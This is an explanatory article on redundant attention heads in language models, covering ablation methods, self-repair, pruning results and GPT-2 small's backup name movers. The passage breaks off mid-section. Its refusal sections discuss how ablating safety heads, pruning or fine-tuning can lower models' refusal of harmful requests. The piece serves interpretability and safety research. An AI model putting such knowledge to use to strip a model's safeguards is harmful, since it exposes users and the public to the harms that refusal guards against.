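# Redundant attention heads and the robustness of safety circuits in language models

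## Attention heads, ablation and what redundancy means

Large language models produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Almost all are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Larger models can have thousands of heads.

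To find out what a head does, researchers commonly ablate it, which means removing or replacing its output or attention pattern, and see what changes. Often very little changes. The head may have had nothing to do with the behaviour, another head may do the same job, or other heads may contribute more once this one is gone. People call all three cases redundancy. Redundancy makes a model harder to explain, because a head that matters can look as if it doesn't. It might also make safety behaviour more robust, since damaging a few heads may not stop a model from refusing dangerous requests if many heads contribute to the refusal.

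### How heads and MLP layers produce a score

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. In each layer, the attention heads compute something from the vector and add the result to it, and then an MLP layer (a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately) does the same. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers.

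An attention head does two separable things. It assigns a weight to the current token and to every earlier token, and these weights, which add up to 1, are its attention pattern. It also extracts some information from each of those tokens, averages it using these weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

Heads within a layer run in parallel and do not affect one another, but a head in layer 10 receives a sum that includes everything layers 1 to 9 have added. Removing an early head therefore changes the input of every later component, which makes compensation possible.

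The stream also carries information past a damaged layer. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers and removed four, six or all eight heads from a single layer. Accuracy stayed close to that of the intact models, but it was averaged over the choice of layer, so the average could hide a large loss at one layer.

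After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. If one holds the rescaling factor fixed, the whole step is linear, as Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, set out:

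logit of token t = w_t · (starting vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) + b_t

Here w_t is the row for token t and b_t is a constant. Each component contributes additively to the score.

Most of the experiments on ordinary language tasks measure the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is right and "John" is wrong. GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 on this task. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so on a sentence with exactly that value the model makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a head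 that makes names in general more likely.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The direct effect of a head is what it adds to the logit difference without passing through later components. It can be calculated from an intact run by taking the dot product of the head's output with w_right − w_wrong. The total effect is the change in the output when the head is ablated and every later component recomputes on the altered residual stream.

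One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. Ablation takes away the head's own share, and it may also break later components that depended on the head. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected this when they ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, and for most layers and prompts they measured the reverse. The gap is self-repair, the part of an ablated component's direct effect that changes in later components make up for. With both effects counted as losses:

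self-repair = direct effect − total effect

In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so changes in later components make up about 0.3. (Strictly, one should use the change in the head's direct effect, since whatever replaces its output may contribute a little of its own.) The amount made up can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, changes in later components would have lowered it by about 0.3 more, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage, not repair.

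A positive gap can arise without backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) splits the gap exactly into three parts. First, the remaining heads and MLP layers may add more to the right answer. Second, heads that normally work against the right answer may do so less when the signal for that answer is weaker. Third, the rescaling factor may change. Ablation tends to shorten the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows, even if no component has reacted. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, extra contributions from the remaining components accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

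### Four ways to remove a head

An ablation has to put something in place of what it takes out, and the choice matters a good deal.

**Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero at every token. Zero is an arbitrary value and may be far from what the head normally produces. Part of a head's output may hardly vary from prompt to prompt, and later components may rely on that part as a fixed offset, which zero ablation also removes. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

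**Mean ablation** replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 samples and averaged separately for each token position. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and leaves whatever is constant, so the choice of reference set determines what is removed. In the Mary-and-John task, it removes which name the head was copying but leaves the fact that the head was outputting a name. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name always occurs twice in the original sentences and averaging over those would have preserved that clue.

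**Resample ablation** replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, which preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Replacement outputs from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the type of question, while those from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum change the language but keep the landmark. Rushing and Nanda took replacements from unrelated text, which preserves little that is useful for the prediction. Because a single replacement gives noisy results, McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15.

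**Even-attention ablation** changes the head's attention pattern so that every token up to the current one gets the same weight. At the tenth token, for example, each of the first ten gets a tenth. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) call this "undifferentiated attention" in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, and compare it with shrinking the head's output almost to zero, which is close to zero ablation. Under even attention, the head still extracts information and adds it to the stream, but it can't select among tokens, so it adds a blend of the whole text so far. A large effect could therefore come from the loss of selectivity or from the blend pushing later components into unusual states.

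Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of a head's signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on one scale, where 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Each method's position on the scale depends on the data, and the experimenter does not choose it. Two studies that ablate the same head by different methods can therefore disagree even if neither made a mistake. The paper also argues that the compensation is already present in the intact model.

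### Circuits and faithfulness

Researchers also use ablation to test claims about whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components that researchers claim work together to produce a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the two usual tests. To test necessity, researchers ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour suffers. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. To test sufficiency, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

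Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency. In the version that Wang and colleagues' circuit made standard, it is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains when only the circuit is intact:

faithfulness = logit difference of circuit alone ÷ logit difference of full model

Their circuit of 26 heads scored 87%, but that score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested published circuits under several reasonable variations of method and often got substantially different scores. With mean ablation, for example, the circuit doesn't have to supply any constant information that the ablation leaves in the rest of the model.

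A circuit can also pass the faithfulness test while leaving out redundant components, which is the test's most important limitation here. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the mechanism. They therefore add a test of completeness, in which they remove the same heads from the proposed circuit and from the full model and check whether the two still behave alike.

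### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

Many heads have no part in a given task. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, and found that removing seven random heads hardly affected performance on questions about spatial relations. Performance collapsed only when around 200 random heads were removed, about 24% of those in the language part of the model. A random quarter of all heads will include roughly a quarter of the ones that matter, so the collapse does not show that the other heads contribute to the task. Those heads may still matter for other tasks.

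Duplicate heads do the same job at the same time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that removing both has a large effect but removing either one has little, which makes each look unimportant. Duplication alone does not produce this pattern. If two heads each add 1.0 to the logit difference and nothing else changes, removing one lowers the difference by exactly 1.0, so its full contribution is visible. Duplicates mask each other when a later component needs the information from only one of them, or when the researcher counts only right answers, since a logit difference of 1.0 gives the right answer just as 2.0 does.

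A backup head is one whose contribution grows when the heads that normally produce the behaviour are removed. Measuring its direct effect before and after the removal distinguishes it from a duplicate. Distinguishing it from an irrelevant head can be harder. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can get identical scores on any measure that tests heads one at a time in the intact model. They can be told apart only by removing the main heads.

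Some behaviours have no compact backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, researchers removed the whole circuit from each of four models and searched the remainder for another. The best candidate had a faithfulness of 0.0004, where 1 would be a full match. The search could have missed a large, diffuse backup.

### A worked example

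In a made-up model, only two heads affect the logit difference. Head A adds 2.0. Head B adds 0.5 while A is present and 1.8 once A is ablated. Ablating B does not change what A adds.

| Heads present | Logit difference | Odds of right over wrong answer | Cost of the removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 2.5 | 12 to 1 | – |
| B only | 1.8 | 6 to 1 | 0.7 |
| A only | 2.0 | 7 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 to 1 | 2.5 |

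A's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.7, so self-repair is 1.3, all of it from B. Ablating the heads one at a time gives 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. These sum to 1.2, less than half of the 2.5 that the heads contribute together. A's figure is too low because B compensates when A is ablated. B's figure reflects what B does in the intact model, but misses the 1.8 that B contributes once A is gone. The missing 1.3 equals the self-repair because B's reaction is the only interaction in the model.

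Counting right answers would reveal even less. The right answer stays ahead with either head gone, so both single ablations would look harmless.

Sufficiency tests err in the opposite direction. Keeping only A preserves 2.0 of the 2.5 logit difference, a faithfulness of 80%, and keeping only B preserves 72%. Two circuits with no head in common therefore both look like good explanations of the same behaviour, although single ablations attribute 28% of the logit difference to A and 20% to B. The completeness test catches the problem because removing A leaves a logit difference of 1.8 in the full model but nothing in a circuit that consists only of A.

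Heimersheim and Nanda compare such pairs to an OR gate, which is on if either input is on. Corrupting one input of an ideal OR gate doesn't change the output, so breaking one part at a time reveals neither input. Restoring one input in an otherwise corrupted run brings the output back, so repairing one part at a time reveals both. The reverse is true of an AND gate, which needs both inputs. Researchers who don't yet know how the parts combine therefore have reason to run both kinds of experiment.

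Real heads behave less neatly than those in the example, but the made-up numbers are not extreme. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's main name-copying heads for the Mary-and-John task together with their backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects, compared with 2.1 times in the example.

### Refusal and the attack success rate

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Zhou and colleagues write the aim of this training as minimising −log p(refusal | harmful request), which means adjusting the weights until a reply such as "I cannot" becomes very probable after a harmful request. The attack success rate measures how often this fails:

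attack success rate = harmful requests the model answers ÷ harmful requests put to it

The attack success rate depends on the model, the list of requests, and the judge, often another program, that decides which replies count as answers. It is also a cruder measure than the logit difference. Each request counts as either a success or a failure, so the rate reflects damage only when a reply changes from refusal to compliance. A model could lose much of its margin and still have an attack success rate of zero.

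Researchers have nevertheless used the same tools to study refusal. They look for safety heads, meaning heads that a study has identified as contributing to refusal of harmful requests, and for a refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that separates requests a model refuses from those it answers. The same ambiguity arises when ablating a head leaves the attack success rate unchanged, because the head may contribute nothing to refusal, or it may have a duplicate or a backup.

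The two-head example shows that redundancy can make a model's circuits harder to find and to test by removing parts, but how large this problem is in real models remains an open question. Another question is whether redundancy makes refusal and other safety behaviour harder to break, either by removing parts or by fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The arithmetic is less useful here, because someone tampering with a model (changing its weights or internal activations to defeat its safeguards) can target more than one head. Fine-tuning can change every head at once, including the backups.

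## Pruning experiments: how many heads can be removed

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller and faster. In 2019 two groups pruned attention heads and found that they could remove most of the heads they tested with little loss in performance. Researchers still cite both groups for the claim that most heads are dispensable. But the groups removed heads in different ways, and only one group left the rest of the model unchanged.

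### Removing heads without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from two models by zero ablation, without retraining. The first model translated English into French. Its encoder reads the source sentence and its decoder writes the translation. It has 96 heads for attention within the encoder, 96 within the decoder, and 96 through which the decoder attends to the source sentence. The second was BERT, a 2018 Google model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

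They first removed one head at a time. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches human ones, and the intact model scored 36.05. Of the 96 encoder heads, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it. The worst single removal cost 0.53 BLEU. (With 96 tests at a 1% significance level, one should expect about one false positive.)

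Michel and colleagues then cut one layer at a time down to its single best head. This did not significantly reduce BERT's accuracy for any of its 12 layers, and most of the translation model's layers could also be cut this way without a large loss. The largest loss, 13.56 BLEU, came from cutting the last layer through which the decoder attends to the source sentence. These results slightly overstate how well a single head performs, because they chose each head using the same data they scored it on. When they chose heads using separate data, the loss was significant for half of the translation model's layers.

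To prune across the whole model, they needed an order in which to remove heads. They multiplied each head's output by a variable ξ, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and calculated how fast the model's loss (its error on the task) changes as ξ moves away from 1:

importance of head h = average over examples of |∂loss / ∂ξ_h|

The importance score uses an absolute value because otherwise examples where a head helps would cancel out examples where it hurts. Heads were removed in steps of 10% of the total, starting with the least important. Removing up to 20% of the heads from the translation model, or up to 40% from BERT, caused no noticeable loss in performance. Beyond those levels, performance dropped sharply. On some other tasks, BERT could lose 50% or 60% of its heads.

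Most heads could be removed individually with little harm, but removing most of them together caused a large loss in performance on the two main tasks. This could be because some heads compensate for each other, as in the two-head example, or because many small losses add up. Michel and colleagues were careful to call a head whose removal does little harm "redundant given the rest of the model".

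The redundancy developed during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, they found that removing heads after the first two passes through the data lowered performance in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives a similar sequence in a mathematical model of a single attention layer. All heads first learn the same average signal, then some diverge in stages to learn finer features. Heads that never specialise add noise, because standard attention weights always sum to 1 and a head can't switch off. This might explain why some removals improved the translations, though the theory covers a much simpler system.

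### Pruning while the model adapts

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads, but they let the encoder keep learning while they did it. Their translation models had 48 encoder heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for open gates to the training objective. A plain count of open gates would not work as a penalty, because it jumps from one whole number to the next and gives training no slope to follow. They therefore made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0, and penalised the expected number of open gates:

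training loss = translation loss + λ × sum over heads of (1 − P(gate = 0))

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed, so the result was an ordinary transformer with fewer heads.

In English-to-Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads (79%) lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on a standard dataset. On film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered it by 0.25.

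Before pruning, Voita and colleagues identified three roles among the important heads. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. One head in the first layer attends to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, all three roles were still present, and the positional and syntactic heads were pruned last.

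With still fewer heads, positional heads began to track syntax as well, which they could learn to do because the encoder's weights were still changing. The decoder's weights were frozen so that it could not take over the lost functions. When Michel and colleagues cut the encoder's heads to 20% without retraining, BLEU fell from 36 to around 30, a loss of about 6 points compared with Voita and colleagues' 0.15. The models, languages and selection methods differ, but retraining probably accounts for much of the gap. The 79% figure therefore shows how few encoder heads the task needs once the encoder has adapted, but not that 79% of the heads were idle beforehand.

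Extra heads also seem to help during training. When Voita and colleagues pruned a model from 144 heads to 26 across all three kinds of attention, it scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 28.41 for a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads.

Both 2019 methods can handle overlap between heads badly. An importance ranking scores each head separately, so it may keep two heads that do the same job and drop the only head that does another. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, group heads with similar attention patterns, keep the most important head from each group, and then fine-tune the model. On a task with five sentiment classes, the accuracy of the larger version of BERT fell from 56.8% to 55.5% with 47% of its heads kept, and to 53.3% with 15% kept. A method that ranks heads individually fell to 31.0% with 15% kept,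 but the comparison is unfair because that method did not include fine-tuning after pruning. The best competing method that did train the weights reached 52.2% and did slightly better than the grouping method on a second task, so the benefit of accounting for overlap looks small. Attention patterns are also an imperfect measure of overlap, since two heads can attend to the same word and extract different information from it.

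In one run on the smaller BERT, Livertovsky and colleagues compared the heads their method kept with those kept by the same competing method. Each method kept 26 heads, and only 11 were the same, yet average accuracy at that size was similar, at 51.0% for one method and 48.4% for the other. There is evidently no single set of indispensable heads that every good method finds, at least when fine-tuning can repair the damage from pruning.

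### Heads that attend to the first token

In recent language models, the higher layers tend to be the easiest to prune. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. A head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token, a fixed marker that opens every text and carries no meaning of its own. Such a head adds nearly the same thing to the residual stream for every text, so removing it has little effect on later components.

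Researchers scored each head by the average attention weight it gives the first token, then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Removing a high-scoring head almost never changed accuracy, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes did. High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers, where removing a head had almost no effect on average. The scores predicted the effect of removal less well in the early layers. Some early layers in Llama had fairly high scores but still affected accuracy, while early heads in the other two models could be removed with little loss of accuracy despite their low scores.

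Pruning by this score barely reduced multiple-choice performance. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average over eight tasks fell from 64.8% to 64.1%, and Qwen3-4B's from 64.9% to 64.3%. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of working, fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, so the multiple-choice average alone is not enough to show that the pruned heads were redundant.

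### Redundant for one purpose

Whether a head looks idle also depends on the text and the scoring rule. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B that attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but becomes active on computer code. *ElastiFormer* (2024) reports that dropping heads from a small Gemma model degrades performance on mathematics and code at different rates. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that several scoring rules flagged different heads, even when each was set to flag about 10% of them.

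An October 2026 experiment shows that pruning heads can have very different effects on a model's ability to predict ordinary text and its ability to recite training data. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) pruned GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, and measured both abilities. They froze all the weights and learned an on-off gate for each head, using passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training objective penalised open gates and any increase in prediction error over the intact model. After 1,000 steps, they took the best gate setting found during training and set the closed heads to zero, which removed 729 heads, or 61%.

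They measured prediction by perplexity on separate WikiText passages. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. To measure memorisation, they gave the model the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens of passages from a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data and generated the most probable next token at each step. They then counted the passages for which the model reproduced the next 16, 32 or 50 tokens exactly.

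| GPT-2 XL | Heads left | Perplexity | Recited, 16 tokens | Recited, 32 tokens | Recited, 50 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| 729 selected heads removed | 471 | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| 729 random heads removed (average of 5 runs) | 471 | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |

Perplexity improved by 0.92, while the number of recited passages fell by 94% at 16 tokens, 91.5% at 32 and 77% at 50. Results were similar for two larger models. Pruning removed 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and 374 of the 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B. Perplexity improved slightly in both, and the number of passages recited at 32 tokens fell from 20,000 to 2,875 and 3,500 respectively.

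Removing random heads from GPT-2 XL reduced recitation even further, so the selected heads are not a special store of memorised text. Selecting which heads to remove did keep the model's predictions intact. (The paper gives exactly the same three recitation counts for removing 558 random heads, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.) Exact recitation is also fragile. If each token independently had a 95% chance of being right, the model would recite a 32-token passage exactly only 19% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that pruning halved the gap between the top two logits on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, but only reduced it from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text.

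When they selected heads using LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, the set was different and contained 558 heads. Accuracy on LAMBADA stayed at 61%, while recitation at 32 tokens fell by 80%. They scored each pruned model only on the benchmark that had guided its pruning, so some of the improvement in perplexity may come from adaptation to Wikipedia-style text, and the effect on other benchmarks is unknown.

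The 729 heads were redundant for predicting Wikipedia articles but not for reciting training data, which shows that a head is redundant only relative to some measured behaviour. Most developers would be glad to lose recitation, but the method did not select for that outcome. If a benchmark contains no harmful requests, pruning can remove the heads that contribute to refusing them without lowering the benchmark score.

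### Refusal after pruning

Work on other kinds of compression supports this concern. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven methods that delete individual weights, store them at lower precision or train smaller copies, and found that how well a compressed model kept its performance did not indicate whether it had stayed safe. But *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that moderate weight pruning made several chat models harder to trick into answering harmful requests, while their benchmark scores held up.

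Few studies have directly measured refusal after head pruning. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that removing any one of the 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusal rate unchanged. This is little evidence about pruning, because Michel and colleagues' models also tolerated almost any single removal but failed when many heads were removed together. Studies that remove heads chosen for their role in safety have found that refusal can fall or rise. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), for example, reports that removing a small share of selected heads increased refusal in reasoning models.

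Other studies removed larger or smaller units than a head. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, pruned 30% of the channels that feed the output step of the attention and MLP layers. In the attention layers, these channels are slices of heads. Llama-2-7B-chat refused 38% of the test prompts after ordinary pruning and 57% when the method protected the channels most active on harmful prompts. The study is small and some of its figures are inconsistent. In models that also take images, *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) recovered much of the safety lost to pruning by restoring a few neurons within safety-critical heads.

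In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) found the clearest drop in refusal. They removed whole layers, heads and MLPs included, from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The intact models refused 66–97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29–51%. Pruning also almost eliminated the models' ability to do mathematics, so the damage was general, and one can't tell how much of it came from removing the heads.

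Their results also show that refusal can change substantially even when a safety benchmark score barely does. Dhoka and colleagues scored safety as the average of two rates, refusal of unsafe prompts and compliance with harmless ones. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and a round of retraining that included no refusal examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, a change some users might prefer. Its safety score was still 99% of the original.

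None of these studies pruned whole heads in a way meant to preserve performance on a general benchmark and then measured refusal. Sok and colleagues did not test refusal, and they warn that their method's effect on bias and toxicity is still unclear. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's models had no safety training, so they had no refusal behaviour that pruning could remove.

### Unused heads and backup heads

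Pruning results also don't show why removing a head was harmless. The head may have been unused, a backup, or a main head whose backup took over, and a graph of performance against heads removed would be flat in all three cases.

The later collapse could occur whether the surplus heads were unused or were backups. Performance would drop either when pruning ran out of unused heads and began removing ones the model relied on, or when it removed the last head able to perform some function. Scores calculated in the intact model can't distinguish these cases either. For example, a head that attends to the first token while the main heads are working might do something else when they are gone. If the model was retrained, the surviving heads may also have learned the function only after pruning began.

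Pruning a backup head, unlike pruning an unused one, removes redundancy that the benchmark did not test. Two pruned models could therefore have identical scores even though one has become much easier to break with further damage.

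## Backup heads in GPT-2 small, and why attribution misses them

The best-documented backup heads are eight in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found them while studying how the model completes the Mary-and-John sentence, and Gong and colleagues later measured how much of the lost signal they restore. Attribution methods, the standard techniques for scoring how much each component matters, rank these eight heads only slightly better than chance.

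### The task and the circuit

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once, so one can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and giving the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

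"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit backwards from the output. To find the heads with a large direct effect, it replaces one head's output at a time with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and lets the change reach the final scores only along routes that avoid other heads. It then looks for the heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the early layers. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

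| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
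| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" once the name movers are gone |

The evidence that the name movers copy the right name is strong. On average, they put 59% of their attention on it. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the model relies on spotting the repeated name by adding a sentence that mentions "Mary" a second time. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

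### How the backups came to light

Most classes contained several heads doing much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once. This should have severely hurt the model's performance on this task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the direct-effect measurement in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative name movers had also changed. Both pushed against the right name less than before, and one now pushed slightly in its favour. (Later work calls the normal behaviour of such heads copy suppression.)

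The eight backup name movers are the heads that belonged to no other class and whose direct effect in the damaged model exceeded 2%, a cutoff that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Only four of them behave like ordinary name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John". The researchers guessed that the model has backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so should reward a model for not depending on any one part.

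Faithfulness alone would not have revealed the backup heads, because a circuit without them and the negative name movers scored about as well as the full circuit of 26 heads. The smaller circuit did worse on completeness, because it stopped working without the name movers and the real model did not. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest completeness test, which searched for the heads whose removal would most separate the circuit from the model. Removing some of the sets it found left their logit differences 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. So the circuit still lacks something that the model can use when damaged.

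### Where the lost signal is made up

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal of the three name movers with one sentence template and zero ablation, where Wang and colleagues had used 15 templates and mean ablation. The intact model's logit difference is therefore 2.57 instead of 3.56. Gong and colleagues added up the direct effects of each group of heads before and after the removal. The table's row for everything else is calculated by subtraction, and some sums differ by 0.01 because of rounding.

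| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers have a direct effect of 2.52 but a total effect of only 0.28, so self-repair offsets about 89% of the loss. The model's odds in favour of "Mary" fall from 13:1 to 10:1.

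The eight backups supply only about half of the repair, and the rest comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined effect changes from negative to positive. Some of that is probably due to the negative name movers weakening, as Wang and colleagues observed, although Gong and colleagues do not break the figure down. It is therefore a simplification to say that the backups take over, even in the circuit that made backup heads well known.

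Removing heads one at a time reveals little of this redundancy. Removing a single name mover lowers performance by an average of 0.10, although the three name movers' direct effects average 0.84. The three single removals add up to 0.30, and removing all three together lowers performance by 0.28, so a researcher who tested only these heads would conclude that their contributions are small and independent. For the eight backups, the single removals add up to 0.37, and removing all eight together lowers performance by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, 1.9 times the 0.67 total from the single removals.

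Even then, about half of the logit difference remains, and the model still favours "Mary" by odds of between 3 and 4 to 1. The eleven heads had a combined direct effect of 3.09 in the intact model, more than the whole logit difference, so other components must also be compensating for their removal.

The backups also contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and their importance grows gradually as name movers are removed. The average loss from ablating a backup is 0.046 in the intact model, 0.059 with one name mover removed, 0.083 with two removed and 0.102 with all three removed. This fits the argument of Ahmad and colleagues that damage does not switch the compensation on.

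### Why scores from the intact model miss backups

Single ablations underestimate the importance of both the name movers and their backups, as they did for both heads in the two-head example. These heads act like inputs to an OR gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that experiments which corrupt parts of a working model can't recover every input to an OR gate. They also showed that the smallest circuit with optimal faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate, while a complete circuit needs all of them. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore tends to leave out the backups.

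To prove that a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head, Gong and colleagues used a made-up model:

output = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is the push towards the right answer, q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are removed, and b is 1 normally and 0 when the backup head is ablated. While the main heads are present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b, which is (1 − q) × w, is zero. A head that has the same activation as the backup but doesn't appear in the formula also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient. Any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore be the same for both.

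Once the main heads are removed, q is 0 and the bracket equals b. The output then depends entirely on the backup head, and it still doesn't depend on the irrelevant head.

The proof only shows that such a case can exist, and it assumes a perfectly dormant backup. GPT-2 small's backup heads contribute a little in the intact model, so measurements are needed to tell how badly attribution scores perform on the real model.

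### What better gradients can fix

Ablating every component separately is expensive, because each one needs its own run of the model. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = (replacement output − original output) · gradient of the model's loss

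The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the output moves from its original value to the replacement. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found two common reasons why this assumption hides important components in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

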